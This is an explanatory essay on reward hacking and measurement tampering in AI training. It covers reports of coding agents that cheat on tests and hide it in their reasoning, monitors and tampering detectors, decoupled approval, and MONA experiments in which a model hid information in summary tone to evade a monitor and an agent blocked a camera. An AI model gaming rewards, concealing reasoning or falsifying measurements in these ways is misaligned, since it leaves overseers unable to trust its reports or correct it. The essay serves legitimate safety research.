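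CAISI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both described coding agents that, during training, found ways to make tests pass without implementing the requested feature or fix. The simulated agent in *REALab* that carried its reward blocks around is a clearer case because it could only have picked up the habit in training, but it is a far simpler system.

Training could turn an occasional trick into a habit. Suppose an AI solves a hard problem honestly in 2% of its attempts and fools the scorer in another 5%. Of the attempts that earn a reward, 5 in 7 are cheats, so training mostly reinforces cheating. If the problem is impossible, every rewarded attempt is a cheat. But if the scorer always restores the tests, a model may try to edit them many times without training ever reinforcing the behaviour.

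Developers could measure how much of the cheating comes from reward by training two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with a loophole open and one with it closed, and comparing how often each cheats on new tasks. A single alarming transcript may be a good reason to investigate, but it isn't enough to determine how much reward contributed.

### Reading the record

Evaluators now catch cheating mostly by reading transcripts of what the model did. CAISI had too many transcripts for people to read, so it used language models as reviewers. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes giving the reviewers a list of known ways to cheat on each benchmark, with examples, and an "other" category for anything new. People then confirmed each successful cheat that CAISI reported. AISI used a similar monitor and estimated how much it missed by running it on cases of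 cheating that people had already identified.

Asking the model whether it cheated is less reliable. AISI found that models didn't consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat, and described them as wrong less than half the time. Reading the model's written reasoning also misses many cases. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, because it decides for itself when to reason in writing, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of the violation in 40% of cases. AISI also saw models consider whether an action would be cheating and then take it anyway.

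All the rates above are lower bounds because they exclude undetected cheating. AISI says that, to the best of its knowledge, no model cheated undetected in its published results, but it acknowledges that this claim has limits. Testing the monitor on known cases helps, but these include only the cheating that someone was able to spot.

METR finds the openness of GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR partly credits this openness to OpenAI's decision not to train the model on its written reasoning, since such training could teach it to hide its intentions. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because they could have learned to evade detection. This seems right, but it means that a falling rate of detected cheating could reflect either less cheating or better concealment, and METR says an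 ordinary evaluation before release can't determine which.

### Real and fake positives

A monitor that reads the record needs to understand it. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) studies what to do when people can't follow the AI's actions well enough to know whether it tampered. The paper uses "measurement tampering" to mean subverting several measurements at once to make the outcome look good.

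Each example in their datasets consists of a text describing some actions, several yes-or-no measurements, and a true answer that the detector never sees in training. The examples fall into two sets:

- In the trusted set, people understand the actions well, and every measurement matches the truth.
- In the untrusted set, measurements are sometimes wrong, and nobody has told the detector when.

When all the measurements are positive, the example is a real positive if the outcome is good and a fake positive if it is bad. The detector has to tell the two apart, and its score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen real positive above a randomly chosen fake one, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

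In practice, the trusted set might come from early in training, when the AI is still imitating people, and the untrusted set from later, after reinforcement learning has made its behaviour harder to follow.

| Dataset | What the detector must work out | Measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Whether a diamond is still in a simulated vault after a short program has run | The vault's maximum shine and hardness, and its printed description |
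| Generated stories | Whether an AI in a story will really reach its profit target | What an auditor would learn from the bank's website, a call to the bank and the transactions |
| Text properties | Whether a text meets a certain condition | Three features that a rewritten version should have if it does |
| Function correctness | Whether a program does what its description asks | The results of 5 to 10 tests |

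In the vault, for example, the program might replace the diamond with an equally hard rock, then falsify the other two readings.

The technique that did best on most of the datasets starts with a language model trained to predict the measurements. To predict a falsified reading, the model may have to detect the tampering. Roger and colleagues therefore trained a small classifier on the model's internal activity to distinguish trusted examples from untrusted ones whose measurements disagree. They hoped the classifier would also detect tampering that had falsified every measurement.

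On the stories, this technique and two related ones beat simple baselines but fell far short of the ceiling, a nearly perfect classifier trained on the true answers. Some classifiers trained on the trusted stories did worse than guessing, because the features they had learned to treat as signs of success were more common in the fakes. On the text dataset, the technique again beat the baselines but fell well short of the ceiling. On function correctness, the baselines did better than the new techniques. On the vault, four techniques beat the baselines, but the paper is inconsistent about by how much. Their results are well short of the ceiling in the main text and close to it in a summary table.

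These results date from 2023 and cover models of up to 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The more lasting limitation is that Roger and colleagues built the tampering into the datasets instead of training an AI to tamper. An AI that learned to tamper through thousands of rewarded attempts might produce fakes that are much harder to recognise.

Mechanistic anomaly detection, a related method, looks for unusual activity inside a model. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested many detectors on models deliberately given quirks. Some detected anomalies very well on some tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. They think the methods may be useful when the stakes are low, but that high-stakes uses will probably need better ones.

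*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) defines the problem as deciding whether an output comes from the same internal mechanisms as a set of examples known to be normal. This still requires a trusted set of examples, and the developer must decide whether an anomaly is bad, since a good new compressor schedule could be as unfamiliar as a falsified log.

Even a good detector is hard to train with if tampering is rare. Suppose the AI tampers in 100 of 10,000 runs, and the detector catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the honest runs. It flags 90 tampered runs and 495 honest ones, so penalising every flagged run would mostly punish honest behaviour. The 10 undetected tampered runs would keep their high scores, and training would favour whatever made them hard to detect.

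### Would independent sensors give tampering away?

Roger and colleagues suggest that tampering may be reliably detectable, partly because a failed attempt can leave evidence. If the AI falsifies two of the warehouse's three temperature readings but misses the third, the readings conflict, whereas all three show the warming if it simply fails to keep the vaccine cold. A misleading explanation of a plan is harder to expose this way because the plan hasn't been carried out yet, so there are no readings to check the explanation against.

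How much this helps depends on whether the sensors fail separately. Suppose each of the three gives a falsely good reading 10% of the time when the vaccine is warm. If these failures are independent, the chance that all three are false is

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001,$$

or 0.1%. In 27% of cases, one or two are false and the disagreement gives the problem away. But if all three send their readings through one computer, and the AI controls that computer 10% of the time, then all three are false together 10% of the time and they never disagree. Each sensor is exactly as reliable as before, but the second and third have added nothing.

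Most real arrangements lie between these extremes, and even a small shared weakness makes it much more likely that all the sensors are wrong together. Suppose the AI falsifies every reading through the shared computer 1% of the time, and the sensors otherwise fail independently, with each wrong 10% of the time overall. All three are then wrong together about 1.1% of the time, roughly 11 times as often as if they were fully independent. Adding sensors can't bring this below 1% as long as they all use the same computer. The owner would do better to send one reading by a route that avoids that computer.

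*Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) offers a more refined way to use several readings. In its model, a false reading changes only that reading, whereas a real fault can affect everything downstream of it. If the far aisle has really warmed, the neighbouring aisles may warm too, so if only one reading has moved, the sensor is more likely to be at fault. The model assumes that anomalies are independent, which is reasonable for worn-out sensors, but an AI that knows how the aisles affect each other could falsify the neighbouring readings to match.

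Training can also destroy the sensors' initial independence. If the owner gives a low score whenever the readings disagree, she penalises clumsy tampering but still rewards tampering that falsifies all three consistently. The 0.1% figure applies to sensors that fail by accident. Once the AI finds a way to make all three fail together, training will reinforce it, and the figure can rise even if the equipment stays the same.

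Disagreement between measurements doesn't prove that the AI tampered with them. A probe may be broken, or someone else may have interfered with it. Roger and colleagues included stories in which another party tampers with the measurements to make the AI look unsuccessful. An owner who blamed the AI for every disagreement would also penalise it for tampering by others, and might teach it to hide genuine discrepancies.

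Evaluators can serve as redundant sensors too. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a training procedure in which several AI judges score the same responses, and further training concentrates on the prompts where their scores differ most. This targets mistakes that only some judges make. If all the judges fall for the same trick, their scores agree and the procedure doesn't prioritize that prompt.

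The warehouse owner's own thermometer would be a more independent check if she brought it on days the AI can't predict, though she could make only so many visits. If the vaccine froze last week and has since returned to the right temperature, her reading will match the falsified log, and she would have to test the vaccine itself to learn that it had frozen.

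## What changes when only the plan is scored

Better sensors and monitors make it harder for an AI to get away with tampering. A developer can also try to make tampering worthless by scoring only the AI's proposals, not their apparent results. If the warehouse owner scores each change before the AI makes it, and next month's log can't alter that score, the AI gains nothing by falsifying the log.

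### Approval-directed agents

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed this kind of system in 2014 and called it an approval-directed agent. The agent estimates how highly its evaluator would rate each available action if she thought about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

A goal-directed chess program plays the move most likely to win, while an approval-directed one plays the move its evaluator would think best, even if the program can see a better one. The approval-directed program may play worse as a result, but Christiano expected mistakes in an approval-directed design to do less damage. An AI with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error from the people who could fix it. Christiano expected an approval-directed agent with an apathetic, careless evaluator to work half-heartedly rather than turn against her.

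The evaluator does have to choose her numbers with care. In one of Christiano's examples, the agent thinks that a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that the evaluator knows whether it will. Suppose she always gives the best action 1 and everything else 0. Driving across then has an expected rating of 0.99, against 0.01 for a detour, so the agent drives across. If she would instead rate a collapse at −1,000 and the detour at 0.9, driving across has an expected rating of

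$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times (-1000) \approx -9,$$

and the agent takes the detour. Her ratings have to convey how bad each mistake would be, as well as which action is best.

Christiano's agent acts on a prediction of the evaluator's rating. To learn to make that prediction, the agent needs real ratings, which must reach the learning algorithm through equipment the agent may be able to interfere with.

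### Scoring an action the AI didn't take

Approval alone doesn't prevent this interference. The *REALab* agent that learned from advice still picked up a reward block once it was next to one. The score for each action arrived after the action had taken effect, so picking up the block raised that action's score. The evaluator could prevent this by scoring every action in advance, but then the AI would have to wait for her at each step.

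*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, by Jonathan Uesato and five DeepMind colleagues, describes a way to avoid the wait. At each step, the AI's policy draws two actions independently. The AI carries out one, and the evaluator scores the other. Training changes only the probability of the scored action. If the action the AI carried out corrupts the score, the corrupted score goes to an unrelated action.

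Suppose the warehouse AI can either adjust the compressor or break into the scoring system. The owner scores adjusting the compressor 1 and breaking in 0, but breaking in adds 10 to the next score recorded. The AI currently chooses each option half the time.

| Average score recorded for | Adjusting the compressor | Breaking in |
|---|---|---|
| The action taken | 1 | 10 |
| An action drawn separately | 6 | 5 |

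With separate draws, each action gains 5 on average, because the AI has a 50% chance of breaking in whichever action the owner is scoring. The compressor again leads by 1, as it does in her own scores.

The general proof is short. Call the scored action k, the evaluator's approval δ, and the corruption c. Let ∇log π(k|s) be the direction in which training must change the policy to make k more likely in situation s. The average change is then proportional to

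$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta + c)\,\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta\,\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\big].$$

The last factor is always zero, because the probabilities of all the actions add up to 1. Tampering therefore makes training noisier but doesn't bias it.

This assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the score whichever action the evaluator is scoring, which the researchers admit is too strong for many real settings. Suppose breaking in adds 10 only to scores for breaking in. The compressor then averages 1 and breaking in averages 5, so training favours breaking in. But if the AI starts out breaking in only 5% of the time, breaking in averages 0.5 and training makes it rarer. The researchers suspect decoupling can work in such cases as long as the AI seldom tampers, but they haven't proved it.

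Researchers tested the method in *REALab*'s simulated world, where the agent had to collect small apples and then stand on a sensor to unlock a room containing a large one. A network trained on secure rewards supplied the approval, so the simulated evaluator could predict very accurately which actions would lead to apples, but it did not judge tampering.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
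|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The 6% is probably accidental, since the agent with secure rewards tampered just as often even though it had nothing to gain. Most of the improvement came before decoupling, when the researchers switched to approval and had the agent maximise it one step at a time. With a second learning algorithm, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%. Each figure is an average of only two training runs, but most of the gaps are large.

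The detector ended 98% of episodes in a test on a separate agent that tampered. But an agent trained against the detector learned to move two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered without setting it off in 46% of episodes.

Decoupling also makes the evaluator's job harder. She has to judge an action that nobody carried out, so she must imagine even its immediate effects.

### MONA's objective

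MONA, which Farquhar and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA choose the action a in state s by different rules:

$$\text{Ordinary:}\quad \pi(s_i) = \arg\max_a \Big( r(s_i, a) + \mathbb{E}\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j) \Big)$$

$$\text{MONA:}\quad \pi(s_i) = \arg\max_a \Big( r^I(s_i, a) + r^A(s_i, a) \Big)$$

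Both rules start with the immediate reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds the rewards that actually follow, while MONA adds the approval term r^A. This term is the evaluator's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects, made without observing the action's later effects. If the AI proposes insulating the loading door, the cost lowers the immediate reward r^I, but the owner, who expects lower bills, can offset this with a high r^A.

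An evaluator can put a lot of work into deciding whether to approve a plan. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that she could run a prediction market or commission a research project, because training doesn't have to keep pace with events. She could also let the AI explain its proposal, although they warn that this gives it more opportunity to mislead her. For AI that operates a computer, a reply in the comments on their post about MONA recommends showing her the immediate result of each action, such as the page that a click opened, to prevent silly mistakes.

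Two theorems in the paper's appendix show how well MONA can perform with good approval. If r^A equals the expected future reward under an optimal policy, MONA finds an optimal policy. If r^A equals the expected future reward under an expert's policy, MONA does at least as well as the expert. At each step, it picks the action that would be best if the expert took over afterwards, so it can outperform an AI that only imitates the expert.

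However, both theorems measure performance by the reward the developer specified, which may be wrong. If fooling a sensor increases the reward, the best-scoring policy will fool the sensor, and an evaluator who approved actions for their expected reward would teach the AI to do the same. She has to base her approval on what she wants to happen, not just on what she expects will score well.

### What the AI still has a reason to control

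Theorem 3.1 in the paper lists the variables the AI has an incentive to control when it takes the action at step i. An AI has an incentive to control a variable if it could score higher by controlling that variable directly. In a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, this requires a chain of arrows from the action, through the variable, to something the AI is trained to maximise.

| | States | Rewards |
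|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | s_i and every later state | r_i and every later reward |
| MONA | s_i only | r^I_i and r^A_i only |

Under ordinary reinforcement learning, an action affects the current state and, through it, all later states and their rewards, and all these rewards count towards the action. Under MONA, later rewards don't count towards the action at step i, so there is no causal path from the action through later states to a reward that counts towards it.

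The evaluator therefore doesn't have to detect a multi-step hack to avoid rewarding it. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an AI that is trained to make money by operating a computer and discovers that it can send phishing emails containing ransomware. The developer's scanner catches the malicious code. If she penalises the AI for each alarm, ordinary reinforcement learning may teach it to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. MONA doesn't teach this, even if the evaluator has never thought about compression, because she has no reason to consider compressed code more useful.

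But MONA's list still includes approval itself, r^A_i. The AI gains by making the evaluator believe that its current action will turn out well, whether or not it will. For example, the warehouse AI could earn a higher score for moving the probes by calling the move a recalibration. A later section covers how well such persuasion works.

Tampering can also happen within one step. If a single action is powerful enough to take over the scoring system before the owner's score reaches it, the AI can raise its score for that same action. MONA doesn't remove the incentive to do this, but recording the owner's score before the AI acts would, and decoupled approval would at least weaken it.

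The theorem also requires approval to be independent of later outcomes, which is no longer true if the evaluator bases approval on simulated results. The theorem describes only what training rewards, so an AI could still pursue a long-term hack for some other reason.

### Tests that are easy to pass

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three experiments. They gave both methods the same feedback and changed only whether later rewards reinforced earlier actions. The first two experiments trained the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash on two-step tasks.

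In the coding experiment, the model read a short programming problem and wrote ten tests for it, then wrote a program to pass them. Another language model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but it wasn't told to consider how much of the problem they covered. The program's score depended mainly on how many of the model's own tests it passed. The researchers measured true performance with better tests that they kept out of training. They also told the model that it was a bad programmer who should write an incorrect solution, because otherwise it was too good at these problems for training to improve it.

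Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write correct but trivial tests. David Lindner, one of the researchers, gives the example of a function that counts something in a list. The model might test it only on an empty list, for which the right answer is zero, and then write a program that always returns zero. Over ten training runs, the model learned to score highly on its own tests but did badly on the researchers'. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests and higher on the researchers'.

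Daniel Filan, who interviewed Lindner for the AI safety podcast AXRP, asked why MONA had worked here. A trivial test is still correct, so a judge that scored only correctness would give it full marks, and the model would have no incentive under MONA to write a thorough one. Lindner replied that the judge probably scored thorough tests slightly higher despite its instructions, and that MONA doesn't push the model towards trivial ones. The team hadn't run a version in which only correctness counted.

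The experiment shows that MONA removes the reward for writing trivial tests. But the preference for good tests came from the judge's leanings and the model's existing habits. If an evaluator rates the first step of a hack the same as honest work, an AI trained with MONA will do whatever it already tends to do.

The model sometimes cheated within a single step too, by writing a program that listed the expected answer to each test. MONA isn't designed to stop this, so the researchers penalised long programs.

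### A summary with a hidden message

The second experiment was about loans. The model summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected it on the basis of the summary alone. Each application mentioned a personal characteristic that was supposed to have no influence on the decision, and a monitor penalised any summary that alluded to it. The researchers constructed the data so that this characteristic always predicted the decision that earned the reward, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that used only cash flow could average at most

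$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 0.4.$$

With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model's score rose well above 0.4, close to perfect, while the monitor's penalty stayed below 0.002 out of a maximum of 1. The researchers then changed only the characteristic in each application. The model's score fell sharply, so the characteristic must have been influencing its decisions. The model had learned to convey the information through the tone of its summaries, which the monitor didn't detect. As far as Farquhar and colleagues know, nobody had previously shown a language model learning to hide information like this through standard reinforcement learning.

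The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and changing the characteristic made no difference. The monitor was no better than before, but under MONA it provided the only score for the summary, so the model gained nothing by hiding a message there for its later self.

### Blocking the camera

The third experiment used a much simpler agent in a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per move. The designer wants only one box in the hole, so a camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. But the agent can block the camera's view with one box and then get both boxes into the hole.

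The researchers based approval on how much reward a well-behaved agent could still earn from each position. An agent trained using MONA with this approval learned to push in one box. When they let the agent optimise over more steps, it became more likely to learn to block the camera.

They also ran the experiment with a neural network instead of exact calculation. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) took the final figures from their released data.

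| | Blocks the camera and hacks | Behaves as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

Heath read these figures from the original data, so they aren't an independent replication. Farquhar and colleagues' plot shows the run with the highest observed reward out of three, and one of the three ordinary runs didn't learn to hack. The 91.5% therefore probably describes an agent that had learned to hack, not how often ordinary training produces one.

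A myopic agent might avoid hacking only because it never discovers the hack. To test this, the researchers started MONA training with an agent that always blocked the camera. It dropped the trick and learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as an agent starting from scratch. This is good evidence that the change in incentives matters, not just the change in what the agent tries.

The researchers then simulated a worse evaluator by adding random errors to the approval. An agent that looked only one step ahead did the task less reliably. But even with large errors, they could find a longer horizon at which the agent performed well and didn't hack. When the hack was harder because blocking the camera took two or three boxes, the agent could optimise over more steps before it started to hack.

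This result is encouraging but easy to overrate. The researchers could see which horizons led to hacking, whereas a warehouse owner who can't detect the hack would have to guess. Very noisy approval also made MONA worse at avoiding hacking than no approval. A real evaluator's mistakes are rarely random. She may consistently overrate one kind of bad plan, and an AI that learns from her scores can learn to propose it.

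### Objections from Ngo and Byrnes

Richard Ngo, who also worked on decoupled approval, criticised this approach in a 2020 post, "Arguments against myopic training". As Filan summarises the argument, an evaluator who approves an action is judging a future she imagines. If she misjudges that future, she rewards the AI for moving towards it before any of it has happened. Suppose an AI submits the first paragraph of a book, and the evaluator imagines a continuation that is in fact propaganda for AI. She approves the paragraph, either because the propaganda has fooled her or because she doesn't recognise it and sees only that the book will sell well. Myopic training has then rewarded the first step of a long and harmful plan.

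Lindner, discussing the coding experiment, responds to doubts like these by saying that the early steps of a hack usually look odd to people. The evaluator doesn't need to recognise the hack as long as she rates its first step below ordinary work. This is plausible for an AI that proposes moving temperature probes next to the cooling coils, but the opening paragraph of a book can look normal even when it is the first step of a hack.

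Lindner also says that MONA gives the AI no incentive to make a bad strategy look good. That seems to conflict with Theorem 3.1, which includes approval among the things the AI has an incentive to control. His claim is true in the narrower sense that the AI gains nothing by choosing the first step of a hack over another action that it could make look equally good.

Farquhar and colleagues think another concern, raised in discussions such as Ngo's, is reasonable. A trained AI might have goals that differ from its reward, and might take a single action that commits its future selves to those goals. Training wouldn't reward this, but the kind of AI that does well in training might still do it. Farquhar and colleagues don't think this is bound to happen, and they expect reinforcement learning to give developers finer control over how an AI relates to its future selves than anyone has over how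 people relate to theirs.

Byrnes made a similar argument in his 2023 post about process-based supervision, which the MONA team confirms is the same idea as theirs. He agrees that it closes off one route to a dangerous AI, in which the AI gains a little internet access by accident, scores better as a result, and gradually learns to break out on purpose. But he thinks another route stays open if the AI does a lot of planning within each step. To win approval, the AI has to predict what the evaluator expects to happen, and her expectations are related to what actually happens. The AI may therefore come to care about long-term results, and training would reinforce this because it helps the AI win approval. Its preferences might conflict with approval only in a situation unlike anything in training, such as a real chance to escape, and by then a low score would come too late.

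Karnofsky suggested in comments on a draft that plan-level feedback might at least make an AI less likely to learn the wrong goal, and Byrnes conceded that this was possible. Lindner doesn't claim that MONA solves the problem. He agreed with Filan that the paper is mostly about bad behaviour that training rewards, rather than bad behaviour that a model has for other reasons.

Byrnes also doubts that such an AI would be much use, even apart from the good plans that nobody can understand. It chooses its next step only by how good that step will look, regardless of whether the project succeeds. He imagines an AI that is designing an aeroplane and proposes to email the bolt supplier about the temperature used to temper the steel. This may be an excellent idea, but to teach the AI to have such ideas, the evaluator must pick out the one useful email from perhaps a million that look much like it.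 She might have to redo a large part of the project to judge a single step.

Another reader of the MONA post worried that the AI would learn to take actions that impress the evaluator but achieve nothing. The team replied with the example of booking a restaurant table. An inattentive evaluator might approve a click on the menu. But she can see what the AI has done so far, so she will next approve going back and then clicking on the booking page. The AI would be somewhat inefficient, but not useless.

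The team also pointed out that true performance rose during MONA training in both language-model experiments. This counters the claim that such training can't teach anything useful, but it doesn't address the aeroplane example, because those tasks had only two steps and the evaluator didn't need to know the history of a long project.

### When to use MONA

Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA does not address single-step reward hacking. A chatbot that flatters users to get a better rating for its current reply will keep doing so. They still see turning multi-step hacks into single-step ones as progress, because they expect a single action to be easier to judge and less dangerous than a long plan.

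Both expectations depend on how much the AI can do in one step. The owner can probably judge the warehouse AI's proposals if each is a single temperature change, but if each is a year's maintenance programme, most of what could go wrong could happen within a single step. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step as large as the evaluator can judge accurately, but small enough that no single step could do unacceptable harm. They acknowledge that this may severely constrain a strongly superhuman AI.

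The MONA paper also doesn't recommend training current systems with MONA. Doing so will usually lower the observed reward, and the team then thought developers could still detect and fix reward hacking before it did catastrophic harm. They would try better monitoring first. In early 2025, they could also say that there was little serious reward hacking. METR and AISI have since recorded cheating that makes this claim harder to defend, although monitors caught many of those cases.

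They make an exception for a developer who can't tolerate even a low rate of disguised failures and doesn't trust her monitor to catch them all. The loan experiment illustrates the danger, because the monitor's score was part of the reward and ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to get past the monitor.

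## How well evaluators foresee what a plan will do

An AI trained with plan-level feedback, with or without MONA, learns to do what its evaluator expects to turn out well. She can be wrong even when nobody has tried to mislead her. If she rejects a good plan, she loses its benefits, and the AI performs less well. If she approves a harmful one, the AI carries it out and training makes similar plans more likely, which makes the AI less safe. Most ways of getting her to approve fewer harmful plans also lead her to reject more good ones.

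### Move 37

Top players who thought AlphaGo's Move 37 was a blunder understood how good it was only after the game. If AlphaGo had learned from a professional who scored each move in advance, it would have learned to play a more ordinary move. That would have harmed nobody, but it would have made the program weaker.

Farquhar and colleagues accept this drawback. They describe the strategies human experts can understand as lying within a spotlight. Ordinary reinforcement learning can lead an AI outside it, whereas MONA gives the AI no reason to go there, so the AI misses brilliant strategies as well as disastrous ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on how good and how bad those strategies are, and on how likely the AI is to learn each kind.

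In Go, a strange move that wins is a good move, because the rules define winning exactly. A strange refrigeration plan that leads to a low bill and a perfect log is harder to interpret. The AI may have found a better way to run the system, or it may have reached a state where the bill and the log no longer reflect what the owner wants. Farquhar and colleagues warn against assuming that people will notice this ambiguity or be able to tell which explanation is right.

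### Refusing what she doesn't understand

The owner could reject any plan she can't follow. Suppose the AI proposes 100 such plans. Ninety would save $2,000 each, and the other ten would each spoil $50,000 worth of vaccine. By rejecting them all, she gives up $180,000 in savings but avoids $500,000 in losses. If each bad plan spoiled only $10,000 worth of vaccine, rejecting them all would cost her $80,000 more than it saved.

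More generally, if a good plan gains G and a bad one loses L, she should approve a plan only if the probability that it is good is above

$$\frac{L}{G + L}.$$

With the more expensive vaccine, this is about 96%. A plan she can't follow will rarely reach that level, so it is sensible to refuse all such plans when the possible harm is large.

But this policy protects her only from plans that she knows she doesn't understand. Suppose she used to run a dairy warehouse, and the AI proposes cooling the stock a little further overnight, when electricity is cheap, and resting the compressors in the afternoon. She did this with milk for years and can follow every step, so she approves the plan with confidence. But some vaccines, unlike milk, can't survive a brief dip below freezing. Asking the AI for more detail wouldn't have helped her notice the problem, because every detail would have looked familiar.

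Withholding approval therefore works only if the evaluator is more accurate when she is more confident. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 405 questions about the results of recent experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. Human experts got about 20% right, and 15 language models got between 14% and 26%. The experts and models also rated how predictable each result was without running the experiment. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on the results they considered least predictable to about 80% on those they considered most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed at around 20% whatever rating they gave.

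A human expert with this much self-knowledge could avoid many mistakes by declining to judge, whereas one of these models would have declined more or less at random. However, 80% is well below the 96% that the warehouse owner needs. The questions may also be harder than most plan judgments, since researchers tend to publish surprising findings and the questions often ask for an exact result, while an evaluator usually has to know only whether a plan will do more good than harm.

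### Research ideas before and after the work

A more direct test is to score plans, carry them out and then score the results. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) did this with 43 research ideas, most of them new ways of prompting language models. Human experts wrote 19 of the ideas, and an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the other 24. Expert reviewers had scored the ideas as written proposals in an earlier study.

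Si and colleagues randomly assigned each idea to a researcher with experience in the field, who spent 103 hours on average running the experiments and writing a short paper. The researchers could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. A panel of 58 expert reviewers then scored the papers without knowing whether a person or an AI had come up with the idea. All scores are out of 10.

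| | Experts' ideas: before | Experts' ideas: after | AI's ideas: before | AI's ideas: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Before anyone carried them out, the AI's ideas scored significantly higher than the experts' in all four rows. After researchers carried them out, the AI's ideas scored lower than the experts' in all four, but these differences aren't statistically significant when each idea's scores are averaged into one. The clearest result is that scores fell significantly more for the AI's ideas than for the experts'.

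The reviewers got the average effectiveness of the experts' ideas about right, predicting 4.83 when the papers later earned 4.78, but they had almost no idea which of those ideas would work. The correlation between predicted and final effectiveness was only 0.02 across the experts' ideas and 0.17 across the AI's. For excitement, the correlation across the AI's ideas was −0.32, so the ideas that reviewers found more exciting on paper tended to get lower excitement scores later.

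These correlations are imprecise. With 24 ideas, a measured correlation of 0.17 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.25 to 0.54. Reviewers also disagreed with each other in both sets of scores, which pushes any correlation towards zero. Even so, an AI trained on the first set of scores would have had little chance to learn which research ideas work.

Many of the first reviewers had imagined the experiments succeeding, which explains the drop in scores better than the changes researchers made to the ideas. One reviewer wrote that an idea would make a solid paper "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough", and admitted that this was hard to predict. The researchers made about three changes to each idea, mostly small. In six of the AI's ideas they replaced an expensive human evaluation with an automatic one, but Si and colleagues got the same result without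 those six.

That reviewer was estimating the value of the idea if it works. Suppose an idea deserves an 8 if it works and a 3 if it doesn't, and has a 30% chance of working. Its expected score is

$$0.3 \times 8 + 0.7 \times 3 = 4.5,$$

but a reviewer who assumes success gives it an 8. An evaluator who makes this mistake will favour ambitious plans with little chance of success. A developer could reduce the problem cheaply by asking evaluators for the two scores and the probability separately.

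The first reviewers also rarely considered details that mattered later, such as whether the experiment compared the method with strong alternatives or how much computing it needed. One of the AI's ideas called for a dataset that didn't exist.

This is good evidence that experts can badly overrate plans, but it covers only one kind of research and an AI model from 2024. The final scores are also reviewers' opinions, so they only approximate true value. Nobody was trying to fool the reviewers, but the AI may have learned in its earlier training to write proposals that sound promising, a problem discussed in the next section.

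### Predicting which experiment will win

Choosing the better of two plans can be hard even for experts. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of published AI research ideas and asked which had performed better on a set of benchmarks. They recruited 25 researchers to judge 45 pairs. Five researchers voted on each pair, and the majority was right on 22 of the 45 (48.9%). This is about chance, although with so few pairs the experts' true rate could be as high as 63%.

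Each expert agreed with the majority 75% of the time, which is not much more than the 69% expected on average if five people voted by tossing coins. The experts were often misled by impressive mathematics, choosing the more complex idea in cases where it had done worse.

Wen and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 on the results of 6,000 earlier comparisons and let it search older papers. It got 64.4% of the experts' pairs right, and 77% of a larger set of 1,585. They report that the language models they tested did no better than chance without this training. That comparison is slightly harsh, because they counted an answer as wrong if it changed when they swapped the order of the two ideas, so a model that answered at random each time would score only 25%.

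Training on past results can matter more than general ability. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a similar task. It chose the better idea 77.1% of the time, against 61.1% for GPT-5, a much more capable model that they hadn't trained for the task. An evaluator can therefore learn, to some extent, to predict results by studying how other people's work turned out. Such training needn't undermine MONA, as long as the results of the AI's own actions don't affect its scores.

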